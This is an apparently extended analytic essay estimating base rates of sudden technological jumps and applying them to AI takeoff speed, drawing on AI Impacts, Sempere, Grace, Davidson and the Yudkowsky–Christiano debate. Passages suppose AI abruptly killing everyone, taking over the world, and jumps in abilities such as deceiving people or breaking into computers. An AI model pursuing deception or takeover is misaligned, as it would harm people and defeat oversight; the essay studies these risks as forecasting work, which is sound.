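Sempere first calculated a yearly rate from the average time between each technology's first mention and its first big jump. The average was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year, matching AI Impacts' averaged rate. But he thought the match was misleading, because printing, aluminium and aviation have histories going back a thousand years or more, and jumps seem to have been uncommon for most of that time. The earliest big jump on his list was printing in 1450, and the next was petroleum in 1850.

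So he dropped printing and counted the years to a jump in each remaining technology from 1750, his date for the start of the Industrial Revolution, or from the technology's own beginning if that came later. The eleven waits were 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years, which add up to 969 and average 88. One jump every 88 years is a 1.1% chance a year, which he rounded to 1%.

Changing the starting date raised the rate about twelvefold, but the larger problem is that all eleven technologies in the sample jumped. Asking only lottery winners how many years they played before winning would overstate the odds in the same way. The 1% is the yearly chance of a jump for a technology that is certain to jump eventually, and nobody knows in advance which technologies those are.

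A fair rate also has to count the years in which other technologies went without a big jump. Sempere's list has 38 of these. He didn't record how long each had existed, but since his clock starts in 1750 and he was writing in 2020, none can have more than 270 years. Suppose that they average 150. Then

yearly rate = 11 ÷ (969 + 38 × 150) = 11 ÷ 6,669 ≈ 0.16%.

Assuming 100 years each gives 0.23% a year, and assuming 250 gives 0.11%. Any reasonable choice brings the rate well below 1%. At 0.16% a year, the chance of a big jump within ten years is 1.6%, whereas 1% a year would give 9.6%. These rates are for jumps that Sempere judged big. If a third of those jumps would pass AI Impacts' test, as he assumed, the rate for large robust jumps is about 0.05% a year.

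Sempere allowed for the technologies that never jump in a different way, by chaining two probabilities. He rounded 4 out of 50 to a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump and multiplied it by the 1% yearly chance for those that do:

10% × 1% = 0.1% a year.

He meant this as a prior for technologies in general and raised it for AI. The multiplication is correct for the first year, but the yearly chance then declines, because each year without a jump is evidence that the technology will never jump. If 100 of 1,000 technologies will eventually jump, each with a 1% chance per year, about 50 of them will have jumped after 70 years. A technology that has not jumped by then is one of 950, of which 50 will still jump, so its chance in the following year is about 5% × 1%, or 0.05%.

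Over ten years this makes almost no difference, since both the chain and a steady rate of 0.1% a year give 1%. Over a century the chain gives 6% and the steady rate 10%. Over a thousand years the chain levels off at 10%, while the steady rate climbs to 63%. Anyone using the chain for a distant date should therefore first calculate the chance that a technology that jumps at some point will have done so by that date, then multiply by 10%.

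AI Impacts' averaged rate, Sempere's first attempt and his chain all come to about 0.1% a year, but their agreement is only weak confirmation of that figure. AI Impacts' rate comes from a collection skewed towards jumps. Sempere's first attempt left out every technology without a big jump, which raised its rate, and included centuries of slow early history, which lowered it. Only the chain is meant to estimate the rate for an ordinary technology in the modern era, and its 10% depends on his guess about how many of his twelve big jumps would still count as big after closer examination.

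### Whether the rate is constant

The formula 1 − (1 − r)^T assumes that a jump is equally likely every year. Most of the jumps in AI Impacts' collection came after 1800, and Grace suggests this is because recent data are better and progress has sped up. But the number of jumps doesn't obviously keep rising after 1800, as it should if faster progress brought more of them. Seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps had happened by 1960. If such events were equally likely in every year between 1900 and 2020, the chance of at least seven out of nine falling in the first half would be 9%. This is weak evidence of a decline, and choosing 1960 as the dividing line after seeing the dates makes it weaker.

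Sempere raised similar doubts about his own rate. A technology might need some minimum time before it can jump, or the chance might differ between the inventor's generation and later ones. None of his eleven waits is very short or very long. If the chance of a jump were a constant 1.1% a year, about one wait in six should exceed 163 years, the longest he found. But the chance of seeing no such wait among eleven is about 15%, and recent technologies have not had time for a long wait. Eleven waits are too few to distinguish a constant rate from one that rises and then falls.

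Some trends also jumped more often than others. The 38 trends had 88 jumps of more than ten years, an average of 2.3 each. If every trend had been equally prone to these jumps, about 4 would have had none, but 18 had none and 14 had two or more. Large robust jumps don't show this pattern. If the 14 of them were distributed at random, about 26 trends would have none, and AI Impacts found 26. There are too few of these jumps to say whether some trends are especially prone to them.

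A first jump may change the chance of further fast progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the pace of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should stop using the old trend to predict further progress. The yearly rate would stay the same, because it applies only until the first jump.

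If jumps come from effort, a year in which a field doubles its spending should have a higher chance of one than a quiet year, so calendar years may be the wrong unit to count. Davidson (2021) faced the same question in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that estimates how soon AGI will arrive. He treated progress as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and tried three definitions of a trial. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when trials were calendar years, 8% when they were defined by growth in the total years that researchers had worked on AI, and 15% when they were defined by growth in the computing power used to develop AI. The last two figures were higher because he expected the number of researchers and the computing power to grow quickly, so each year contained more trials.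 He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become, and his figures are for the arrival of AGI, which could happen without a jump. But the choice of trial could change a jump rate by a similar factor.

Davidson admits that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He compared it with a model in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, and the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two. If the same holds for jumps, wrongly assuming a constant chance would matter much less than the choice between 1% and 0.1% a year.

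### Laplace's rule when cases are few

The plain frequency is a reasonable estimate when the reference class is large, but it can be absurd when the class is small. AI Impacts followed two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years in either. The plain frequency would put the probability of such a jump at 0%, but two trends are far too few to justify that certainty.

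The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that never gives zero. After S successes in T trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(S + 1) ÷ (T + 2).

The formula assumes that, before any trial, every chance of success from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. For the two AI trends it gives 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. For Sempere's 12 big jumps in 50 technologies it gives 13 ÷ 52, also 25%, compared with a plain frequency of 24%. The two imaginary cases barely change the result when there are 50 real ones, but with only two real cases the answer depends heavily on the assumption.

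The rule has another problem when the trials are stretches of time, because its answer then depends on how finely time is divided. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1 in 3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Dividing time still more finely brings the figure toward 50%, although the evidence is the same.

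Their remedy is to assume that events arrive at some unknown rate and to choose a prior for that rate which doesn't depend on the unit of time. If S events happened in T years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − (1 + t ÷ T)^−(S + 1).

The exponent becomes −S if the observation period was chosen to begin with the first event, because that event was then certain to be in the data. The choice of rule matters little when there are many events. Based on Chile's 14 largest recent earthquakes, the chance of another before 2030 was 56% by this method and about 60% by Laplace's rule applied to years. Based on only the last three, it was 62% by this method and 76% by Laplace's rule applied to months.

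This method works well on the pooled record of jumps. With 11 big jumps in 6,669 years, the chance of one in the next ten years is 1.8%, close to the 1.6% from the plain rate. It works badly on a single technology. If AI research had gone 70 years without a jump, the formula would give 1 − (1 + 10 ÷ 70)^−1, or 12.5%, for the next ten. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. The record of other technologies gives good reason to expect a long wait.

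Discarding an event that was certain to be in the data also helps check AI Impacts' sample. People often suggested a trend because they thought it had jumped, so its first jump is weak evidence of how common jumps are. A second jump is better evidence, since fewer people would have chosen the trend because of it. Two of the 12 trends with a large robust jump (17%) had a second, and both measured speeds across the Atlantic. Even that rate is probably too high for ordinary technologies, because a trend that has jumped once may be unusually prone to jumping.

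Davidson objects to the starting assumption in Laplace's rule. Applied to AI research from 1956, with a year as the trial, it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. With months as trials, the second figure becomes 99%. He replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability taken from comparable projects, choosing it to suit the length of the trial so that switching from years to months makes no real difference. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the result as a generalisation of Laplace's rule. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and n trials have failed, the chance for the next trial, in the simplest version, is

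1 ÷ (N + n).

This version combines the historical rate of jumps with the number of years a technology has gone without one. The table applies it to a technology that has gone 70 years without a large robust jump, which is about the age of AI research.

| First-year probability | Chance in the 71st year | Chance over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 (Sempere's rate for technologies that jump) | 0.6% | 6% |
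| 1/1,000 (Sempere's chain) | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 learns very little from 70 years without a jump, because such a low rate makes them likely. The starting rate therefore matters more than the update. But the bottom row gives 0.09% for the 71st year, while Sempere's chain, which also began at 0.1%, gave 0.05%. In Sempere's chain, a technology either will never jump or has a 1% chance each year, so a long wait is fairly strong evidence that it will never jump. Davidson's rule spreads belief over many possible rates, including very low ones, and a long wait is consistent with most of them.

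All these versions treat trials as independent although technology improves over time, an objection raised in *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*. A year of AI research builds on the years before it, so 70 years without success may be partly preparation. The objection is strong for the arrival of AGI, since accumulated progress plainly brings the goal closer. It is weaker for jumps, because steady accumulation moves a technology along its trend, while a jump departs from it. There are exceptions, such as the first non-stop transatlantic flight, which had to wait until aeroplanes had enough range. In such cases the chance of a jump rises as the threshold gets nearer, and a rate based on the calendar would miss that increase.

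## Narrowing the estimate to the jump that matters

The 24% estimate is the chance that a technology jumps at any point in its history, whereas the jump people fear would come as AI reaches human level. Rohin Shah, who reviewed Sempere's twelve big entries and was later first author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, accepted the 24% but thought the figure for AI should be much lower. In a comment on a debate among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he argued that the feared jump would have to be enormous and come at that particular point, without any cause we can now see, in a field that is sixty years old and attracts a lot of effort. Together, he wrote, these facts would push him "way lower than 5%", if he ignored the chance that his whole way of thinking was mistaken.

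### Where on the curve the jump falls

Suppose that only a certain share of AI's progress curve is critical, the stretch just before and after human level. If a jump is equally likely to fall anywhere on the curve, then

chance of a jump in the critical stretch = chance of a jump anywhere × critical share.

| Critical share of the curve | Starting from 24% | Starting from 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
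| 10% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 12% | 4% |

Shah said a 5% chance of a jump in a specific region is easily compatible with a 24% chance overall, but he didn't say what share of the curve that region covers. The two figures imply about a fifth. If AI's history runs for a century from 1956, a fifth is twenty years. A forecaster who cares only about the five years around human level would use a 5% share of the curve and get about a 1% chance of a jump in that period.

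Some of the curve is already behind us, but this changes the estimate little. If 70% of the curve had passed without a big jump, the chance of one in a critical 10% stretch would rise from 2.4% to 2.9%.

A bigger problem is that the multiplication treats a jump as a single point, when a jump covers a range of progress. According to Grace, in the trends that had a large robust jump, such jumps supplied 38% of all progress on average. If Sempere's big jumps covered the same share, the chance that AI passes human level inside one would be 24% × 38%, or 9%. Starting from 8% instead of 24%, it would be 3%. This calculation fits Shah's question better than one based on a share of calendar time, because he asked about a jump at a certain level of ability rather than in certain years. Requiring the jump to come at that level therefore lowers the 24% a good deal, but probably not below 5% without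 Shah's other reasons.

### Visible causes and sheer size

Of those, the effort already spent matters because researchers who have worked on something for decades have probably found most of the easy improvements.

Shah also noted that nobody can point to anything that should cause a jump in AI. He thought people could have foreseen the jumps that came from exploiting new physics, as with nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. He took this to be his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and leading proponent of fast takeoff. Shah was unconvinced by Yudkowsky's view, as he understood it, that general intelligence is a different sort of thing from what today's neural networks do, so that finding it would be like finding new physics.

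The ten large robust jumps partly support him, and the intercontinental missile is his best case. A ballistic missile flies without power for most of its journey, so it has to start very fast to go far. Grace calculates that crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest takes about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the aeroplane trend in the late 1950s. Anybody who saw rocket speeds climbing faster than aeroplane speeds could have predicted that the record would jump once rockets could cross the Atlantic.

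Physicists, by contrast, did not expect the jump in superconductors. They understood the 1957 theory that explained superconductivity to rule it out above about 30 kelvin, and thirty years later a material superconducted at more than 90. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. Grace has little idea why the Paris Gun shot so much higher than earlier guns, beyond a suggestion that the German army wanted to frighten Parisians more than to hit targets.

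So the lack of a visible cause is evidence against a jump, but not very strong evidence. If about half of all jumps give no warning, and technologies that are not going to jump almost never show a convincing cause, the likelihood ratio is about ½, which would lower a 5% probability of a jump to 2.6%.

The size of a jump is harder to put a number on. Shah compared the jump under debate to the first weapon able to destroy a city also being able to destroy the Earth, which seemed to him far larger than any jump on Sempere's list. Years of progress are a poor measure of how much of the world an advance disrupts. Four of the ten large robust jumps amounted to more than a thousand years of progress, but two of those were transatlantic telegraphs, and the first telegraph was slower than a ship for long messages.

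Shah also expects AI to matter far more than most technologies, so he thinks a jump of ordinary size in some underlying trend could still have extraordinary effects. He put more probability on milder versions of a jump, such as a sudden acceleration of the economy, than on a world that looks much like today's until everybody dies.

His reasons also overlap. A very large jump covers more of the curve than a modest one, so it is more likely to carry AI past human level. Applying one discount for the jump's size and another for its place on the curve, as if they were independent, makes the estimate too low.

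### A jump in any important ability

An objection in the comments on Sempere's post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, is a reason to raise the estimate again. The commentator argued that Shah and others were making jumps sound harder than they are, because they chose one advance, found the measure on which it made progress, and asked whether that measure had jumped. But a jump on any strategically significant measure would matter. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might have followed the trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and still have been a jump in reasoning, common sense or writing code. The commentator didn't think GPT-3 had been such a jump, but used it to illustrate the problem with the method.

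The size of this effect depends on how closely the abilities are linked. Suppose ten abilities matter and each has a 2% chance of jumping near human level. If they are independent, the chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If they always jump together, the chance stays at 2%. Language models learn many abilities in the same training run, so the chance is probably somewhere between the two.

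This formula works only with a rate for single measures. Sempere's 24% already counts a jump in any aspect of a technology that he happened to notice, so scaling it up by the number of abilities would count the same thing twice.

The kind of ability also matters. Grace separated out measures of product features, meaning things that are good to have but are not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. For large jumps, the averages were 2 and 0.3. If developers are mainly trying to make AI systems useful at work, an ability such as deceiving people or breaking into computers may be a feature in this sense, and more likely to jump than the scores developers compete on.

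AI Impacts discusses a related argument that uneven skills could cause a jump. To replace a person at a job, a system has to be good enough at every part of it, so by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. For example, cars safe enough to drive themselves might be superb at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when they become common. AI Impacts replies that the same should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. New technology also usually works alongside people before replacing them, which spreads the change out.

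The group's broader reply is that a jump in anything important should also show up in a general measure that people already care about, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This helps limit the list of abilities to consider. A jump in diagnosing cancer would barely change the general measures, while a jump in persuading voters or designing weapons would soon change a measure of political or military power. But the reply depends on somebody already tracking the right general measure.

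### Why years are the wrong unit for AI

AI Impacts ignores any jump of less than ten years. That is sensible for bridges, but on a measure that doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or roughly a billionfold improvement. A large jump requires a hundred years of progress, which would be 300 doublings, or a factor of about 10^90, so none of the jumps people fear from AI would qualify.

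Shah used a pace like this when he considered whether a government might be hiding an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He imagined a secret American project that had been running for five years and was about to finish. It would cost around $1 trillion, when the largest known AI projects cost around $100 million, so it could use about 10,000 times the computing power, or 13 doublings. Shah calculated that, at the rate the largest training runs were then growing, the secret project would be slightly under four years ahead. That would not be a large robust jump, and he thought AI Impacts' method might not register it at all.

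Shah therefore thought that a large jump in spending on AI was infeasible. But such a project could still be harmful even if its lead were under four years, because people worry about a developer having 10,000 times the computing power of its nearest rival. The lead also depends on what everybody else is spending. If the largest open projects cost $10 billion, a secret $1 trillion project would be only 100 times bigger, putting it less than two years ahead at the same pace.

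The table shows the same conversion for past jumps. It lists how far ahead each event's improvement over the previous record would have put it on a measure that doubles every four months.

| Event | Improvement | Years ahead of its own trend | Lead if the measure doubled every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | about 2,250 times | about 7,000 | 45 months |
| First intercontinental missile | 35 times | about 500 | 21 months |
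| Paris Gun | 25 times | 227 | 19 months |
| *Great Eastern* | 5 times | about 400 | 9 months |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 5 times | over 1,000 | 9 months |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 4 times | 351 | 8 months |
| Ceramic superconductor | 2.7 times | 140 | 6 months |

The comparison is crude, because making a ship five times heavier is not an equal achievement to giving an AI system five times the computing power. Still, every one of these events, including the atomic bomb, would fall well short of ten years in a fast trend, so the rule used to identify them in slow trends would miss them.

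Months of lead over rivals may therefore be a better unit. The lead is the number of doublings gained multiplied by the time a doubling takes, assuming that rivals stay on the old trend. A tenfold advance on a measure that doubles every four months is a lead of 13 months. Whether that is a lot depends on how long AI takes to go from automating AI research to true superintelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, considers sudden large leaps in intelligence unlikely but thinks this transition might take months or years. If it takes one year, a developer 13 months ahead could complete it before its closest rival had begun, but the same lead is much less alarming if it takes five.

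Rivals can also catch up faster than the old trend by copying, and a lead matters more if nobody knows about it. Paul Christiano has suggested that when a technology seems to appear suddenly, the usual reason is that a private project worked on it for a while without publishing, so outsiders saw a jump where insiders had seen steady progress. He thinks this is becoming rarer in AI.

The historical frequency no longer applies once the unit changes. The 8% estimate is for jumps of at least a hundred years, mostly on slow trends. A forecaster who wants to know how often somebody gains a one-year lead in a fast-moving field would have to recount the cases, measuring each jump as a multiple of the previous record and noting how quickly competitors matched it.

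### Doublings of world output

Another way to avoid counting years of progress is to measure AI's effect on the economy. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks that slightly worse versions of a powerful technology usually come first and have nearly as much effect. He expects AI to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year before any AI can double output in a year, and probably some years before.

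AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes the two cases Kokotajlo found that pass the test. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC and had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and probably had not done so in any earlier stretch of 24,000 years. No later period qualifies, including the Industrial Revolution. The growth after 1300 comes close, but output had already doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200 and then fallen, so part of the later growth was recovery.

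Christiano had said he chose his threshold to be faster than any precedent. He withdrew that description when somebody pointed out these two cases, though he was sceptical of the numbers and expected later research to soften them. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person, so two cases from that period are a weak basis for a frequency.

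A takeoff that passes the test as slow could still feel very fast. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can do any work that people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Setting human output at a constant 100 gives:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
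| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles in a single year between years 5 and 6. In the four years before that, it grows from 101.2 to 200, and even slight growth in human output would make that a full doubling. This takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition, although growth rises from 2% to 100% in four years.

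AI output that triples each year is close to the dividing line between passing and failing the output test. If AI output doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold each year, and the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced a sixth as much as people. AI would have added 17% to the economy over the previous four years. That takeoff would be fast even though AI output stayed on its trend. The output test measures how steep the trend is when AI becomes a large part of the economy, so we can't estimate the probability of failing it from how often jumps have happened in the past.

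People therefore give much higher probabilities on this test than for a large jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist in that debate, gives about a one-third chance of a fast takeoff. His own estimate was about 30% on his definition, and 10% to 20% for the more extreme world Yudkowsky describes. Another participant gave a probability as high as 85% on the output definition, but would have given a different figure on an intuitive one.

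Yudkowsky objects to the measure itself. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his response to the essay and the conversation that followed, he says he mainly expects growth to stay around 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone. He thinks world output tends to stay on trend because so much besides technology constrains it. Designing vaccines faster, for example, adds little if design already takes a day and regulators take up the rest of the time. The first AI able to escape such limits might therefore come before any economic boom.

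On that view, the test can give the answer "fast", but never in time to help anybody. It can give the answer "slow" only if companies widely adopt pre-superhuman AI, and regulators allow it, in the years before something stronger arrives. Output is a useful definition for forecasters to bet on because statisticians already measure it. As a warning, it would be late if the danger came from a system in a laboratory rather than one spread through the economy.

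### How often growth rates change

A forecaster worried about the steepness of the trend needs a different base rate, the frequency of sharp changes in growth rate. Grace counted such a change in 15 of her 38 trends (39%), and in all but one of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. So at least 70% of the 20 trends with a jump of more than ten years also changed pace sharply, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without such a jump.

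Some of this overlap probably comes from the method. If progress speeds up to m times its old pace and the next record arrives t years later, the measured jump is

t × (m − 1) years.

A tenfold acceleration with a three-year gap between records therefore looks like a 27-year jump, even if progress between the records was steady. Light intensity may be an example. Grace measured a large jump in 1943, when researchers produced intense flashes using argon gas, but did not consider it robust. The acceleration was clearly more important than the jump, as the rate of improvement rose from about 0.5% a year to an average of 90% a year over the following 65 years, mostly through lasers.

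The 39% is also too high for an ordinary technology, because the trends were collected as suspected jumps, and jumps tend to come with changes of pace. Correcting for this selection lowered the rate of large robust jumps from 32% to 8%. If sharp changes of pace are overrepresented to the same degree, their rate for an ordinary technology is about 10%, though this is a rough guess.

Shah's argument about where on the curve a change happens applies less strongly to changes of pace than to jumps. A jump in the 1990s has no bearing on whether AI passes human level abruptly, because progress afterwards went back to its trend or started a new one. A permanent acceleration at any earlier time leaves the trend steeper when it reaches human level, so much more of the curve matters than for a jump. However, forecasters have time to notice an early acceleration and redraw their trend lines, whereas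 they get at most a few months of unusual data from one that begins close to human level.

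## Adjusting for the ways AI differs from other technologies

A feature of AI should change the prior only if it is commoner, or rarer, among technologies that jumped than among those that did not. Its likelihood ratio is

share of jumping technologies that have the feature ÷ share of other technologies that have it.

If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and the feature tells us nothing, however dramatic it sounds.

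A feature that most technologies share can't have a large ratio. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 technologies will jump (the 8% estimated earlier) and that 900 of the 1,000 have the feature. Even if all 80 are among the 900, a technology with the feature has an 80 in 900 chance of jumping, or 8.9%. If only 200 had the feature, the chance could be as high as 40%. The base rate already includes the effect of features that nearly all technologies share, so a forecaster who raises the base rate for such a feature counts the feature twice.

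AI Impacts reviewed the usual arguments that AGI is especially likely to come with a jump. None convinced the group to raise its estimate above the base rate, although it considers the question open.

### Which kinds of measure jump

We can calculate the ratio from data for one sort of feature, because AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by what they measured. Some trends measure the product features discussed earlier, such as the size of a ship. Others measure technical features, which are basic physical quantities such as the intensity of light. Performance measures roughly capture the purpose of the work, such as cotton cleaned per person per day. The counts are for jumps of more than ten years.

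| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Share of the 20 that jumped | Share of the 18 that did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 65% | 17% | 3.9 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 20% | 22% | 0.9 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 10% | 22% | 0.45 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5% | 39% | 0.13 |

AI capability could belong in any of the first three rows. A score on a test of general ability is closest to a performance measure, since the leading developers are trying to increase general ability. A model's accuracy at predicting text is more like a technical feature. A side ability, such as skill at deception, is more like a product feature. Starting from 8%, the three ratios give 4%, 7% and 25%. A forecaster worried about AI's general ability should therefore adjust slightly downward, and one worried about a dangerous side ability should adjust upward.

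The downward adjustment rests on six trends. The ratio would rise from 0.45 to 0.8 if one of the four performance trends without a jump turned out to have one, and fall to 0.2 if one of the two jumps turned out to be an error. Six trends picked at random from the 38 would include two or fewer with a jump 28% of the time, so the low count could easily be luck. None of the six trends had a large jump, which would give a ratio of zero and imply that a large jump is impossible, but six trends are too few to support that conclusion.

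The ratio for product features is harder to explain by luck. Sixteen trends picked at random would include 13 or more with a jump only about 0.3% of the time. But that calculation assumes the 16 trends are independent, and they are not. For example, two of them are the weight and the cargo capacity of ships, and the *Great Eastern* caused a jump in both.

AI Impacts looked for trends that people suspected of jumping, which inflates the base rate. This alone doesn't distort the ratio, because the ratio compares shares within each group. Medical researchers rely on the same fact when they recruit patients who already have a disease and compare their habits with those of healthy people. But the ratio would be distorted if people notice some kinds of jump more easily than others, which Grace raises as a possibility. For example, the tallest building in the world is more famous than the best particle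 accelerator. If people were twice as likely to suggest a jump when it occurred in a product feature, the corrected ratio would be 2.9.

A forecaster also has to be able to observe the feature before the jump. When Grace sorted the trends by shape, ten looked linear at some times and exponential at others. All ten had a jump, compared with about half of the 20 that kept a single shape, so the ratio for a changing shape is infinite. But a jump can itself make a trend stop fitting its earlier shape, so the ratio is useless for prediction.

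Nobody has made such a table for the other features that people cite. For those, we can only ask whether AI has the feature, how many other technologies have it, and whether it seems to have caused past jumps.

### Features that most products share

Raising the probability because AI is cheap to copy is clearly double counting, since nearly all software is cheap to copy. AI Impacts also explains why copying rarely causes a jump. A better audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse, and people who already have a decent player are in no hurry to change.

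If somebody released human-level AI software into a world with nothing close to it, the software would quickly be copied onto a great deal of hardware, and the total amount of intelligence in the world would jump. But the software would already be a jump in quality before it was copied. Copying can therefore make a jump matter much more without making one more likely, so a forecaster should allow for it when estimating the damage but not the probability.

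A variant of this argument starts from the computing power needed for training. Developers use computing power to search for a good design, train a system of that design, and run it. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy. If a developer trains a system on 100,000 chips and each copy needs one chip to run, the developer can run 100,000 copies on the day training ends. AI Impacts replies, as before, that those chips could already run 100,000 copies of the previous system. The argument would be strong if the search produced a design much better than usual, or if the first working design were already far better than any other way of doing the work, but the jump would then come from the design rather than the number of copies. AI Impacts is less sure of its reply here and thinks it may have missed a stronger version of the argument.

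### Starting high

The definition of a jump excludes a rise from zero, but some new technologies score high on some measure when they first appear. The first aeroplane flew neither far nor fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a tiny one first. AGI might likewise have a lot of some important quality from the start. The reasons people give for expecting this are that AGI would be an unusually new kind of thing, its mature form would be extremely powerful, and a poor version might be of little use.

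AI Impacts replies that qualities that start high tend to be unimportant, like the width of an aeroplane, because a sudden gain in an important quality would also show up in some broader measure. The group also saw no sign that the technologies that matter most when mature make the largest jumps when new. Of the jumps it had documented when it wrote the review, nuclear weapons were arguably very important, but superconductors, rocket cars and slightly faster aeroplanes were not. People have general intelligence and vary a lot, which is evidence against the claim that poor versions of it are useless.

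A single counterexample would revive the argument, namely a technology that started high on something important without causing a jump in any broader measure. Historical data showing that the most valuable technologies tended to start high would also help.

### Thresholds

The first non-stop transatlantic flight was a sudden jump in crossing speed because aeroplanes needed enough range to cross without stopping before their speed mattered. The first aircraft to cross in several hops, a few weeks earlier, took more than ten days.

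The size of a threshold jump is t × (m − 1) years, the same formula given earlier for a long gap between records. Here m is the new technology's rate of improvement divided by the existing record's, and t is the number of years between when the new technology matches the record and when it qualifies.

The 1919 crossing came about 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight and was a jump of 351 years, so aeroplanes must have been gaining speed more than twenty times as fast as ships. The first intercontinental missile fits the same pattern.

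AI could have thresholds like these. Suppose that people in some job get 1% faster each year, while the AI system that might replace them doubles its speed each year but makes too many mistakes to work alone. Each doubling equals about 70 years of 1% growth, so once the system passes people in speed, its lead grows by about 69 years of human progress each year. If it becomes reliable enough to replace them five years after passing them, the speed of work in that job jumps by roughly 340 years of progress at the earlier rate. That would be a large jump by AI Impacts' definition, even though every underlying trend was smooth.

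Unreliable AI is still useful in many jobs, though the calculation treats it as useless, like an aeroplane that can cross only half an ocean. A person can give the system part of the work and check the result, and the speed of the two together then rises gradually. AI Impacts makes the same point in reply to the argument from uneven skills, but admits that it doesn't cover every skill. A computer that reacts very quickly but drives badly can't make a human driver react faster. Threshold jumps are therefore most likely in work that nobody can split up or supervise at a useful speed. The argument from uneven skills is also a threshold argument, with the weakest skill as the threshold, so a forecaster should use a single likelihood ratio for both arguments.

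Other threshold arguments concern value. Boats may improve smoothly but at some point become able to reach the next island, and smooth progress in AI could likewise produce a sudden change in its economic value or its ability to take over the world. AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical in which guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second, and today's guns reach 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun, so bullet speed would jump when it arrived. But buyers would gain little, because the price would have risen almost as much as the usefulness. Nuclear weapons offer some support for this argument, since they jumped in energy per unit of weight but not clearly in cost-effectiveness.

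This reply assumes that somebody knows where the threshold is and can pay to reach it. Grace notes that people seem not to have realized nuclear weapons were possible until developing them on a huge scale was already well worth it. If nobody knows about an AI threshold, nobody can invest in advance because of the gains expected from crossing it.

AI might face an unusual threshold at the point where it overtakes human workers, because few technologies overtake something as widespread as people. A small improvement that takes a system from slightly worse than a person to slightly better might raise its earnings from nothing to a great deal. But people differ in skill, and the gap between a person and a machine differs from task to task, so the change should come in many small steps. The argument for a sudden jump would be stronger if human abilities turned out to fall within a very narrow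 range on some skill that matters everywhere.

### New principles and sudden investment

Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain their jump. They used a newly discovered physical process, they received a sudden burst of money (the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars), people realized late that they were possible, and they work only above a critical mass of material. These features are connected, since the late realization made sudden spending worthwhile, so adjusting for each one separately would overcorrect.

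A new physical principle is the most promising predictor of the four. Two of the ten large robust jumps, nuclear weapons and the ceramic superconductor, came with major advances in basic science. But Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 advances of similar importance, so about 3% of them came with such a jump. Penicillin is among the 70, and she found no jump from it. Probably many fewer than 70 gave people a new ability straight away. If 20 did, the rate is 10%, close to the 8% for ordinary technologies. So a new principle may not make a jump likely, even if jumps often involve one.

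The previous step already lowered the estimate because nobody can point to a cause for a jump in AI, so lowering it again because AI has no equivalent of nuclear fission would count the same fact twice.

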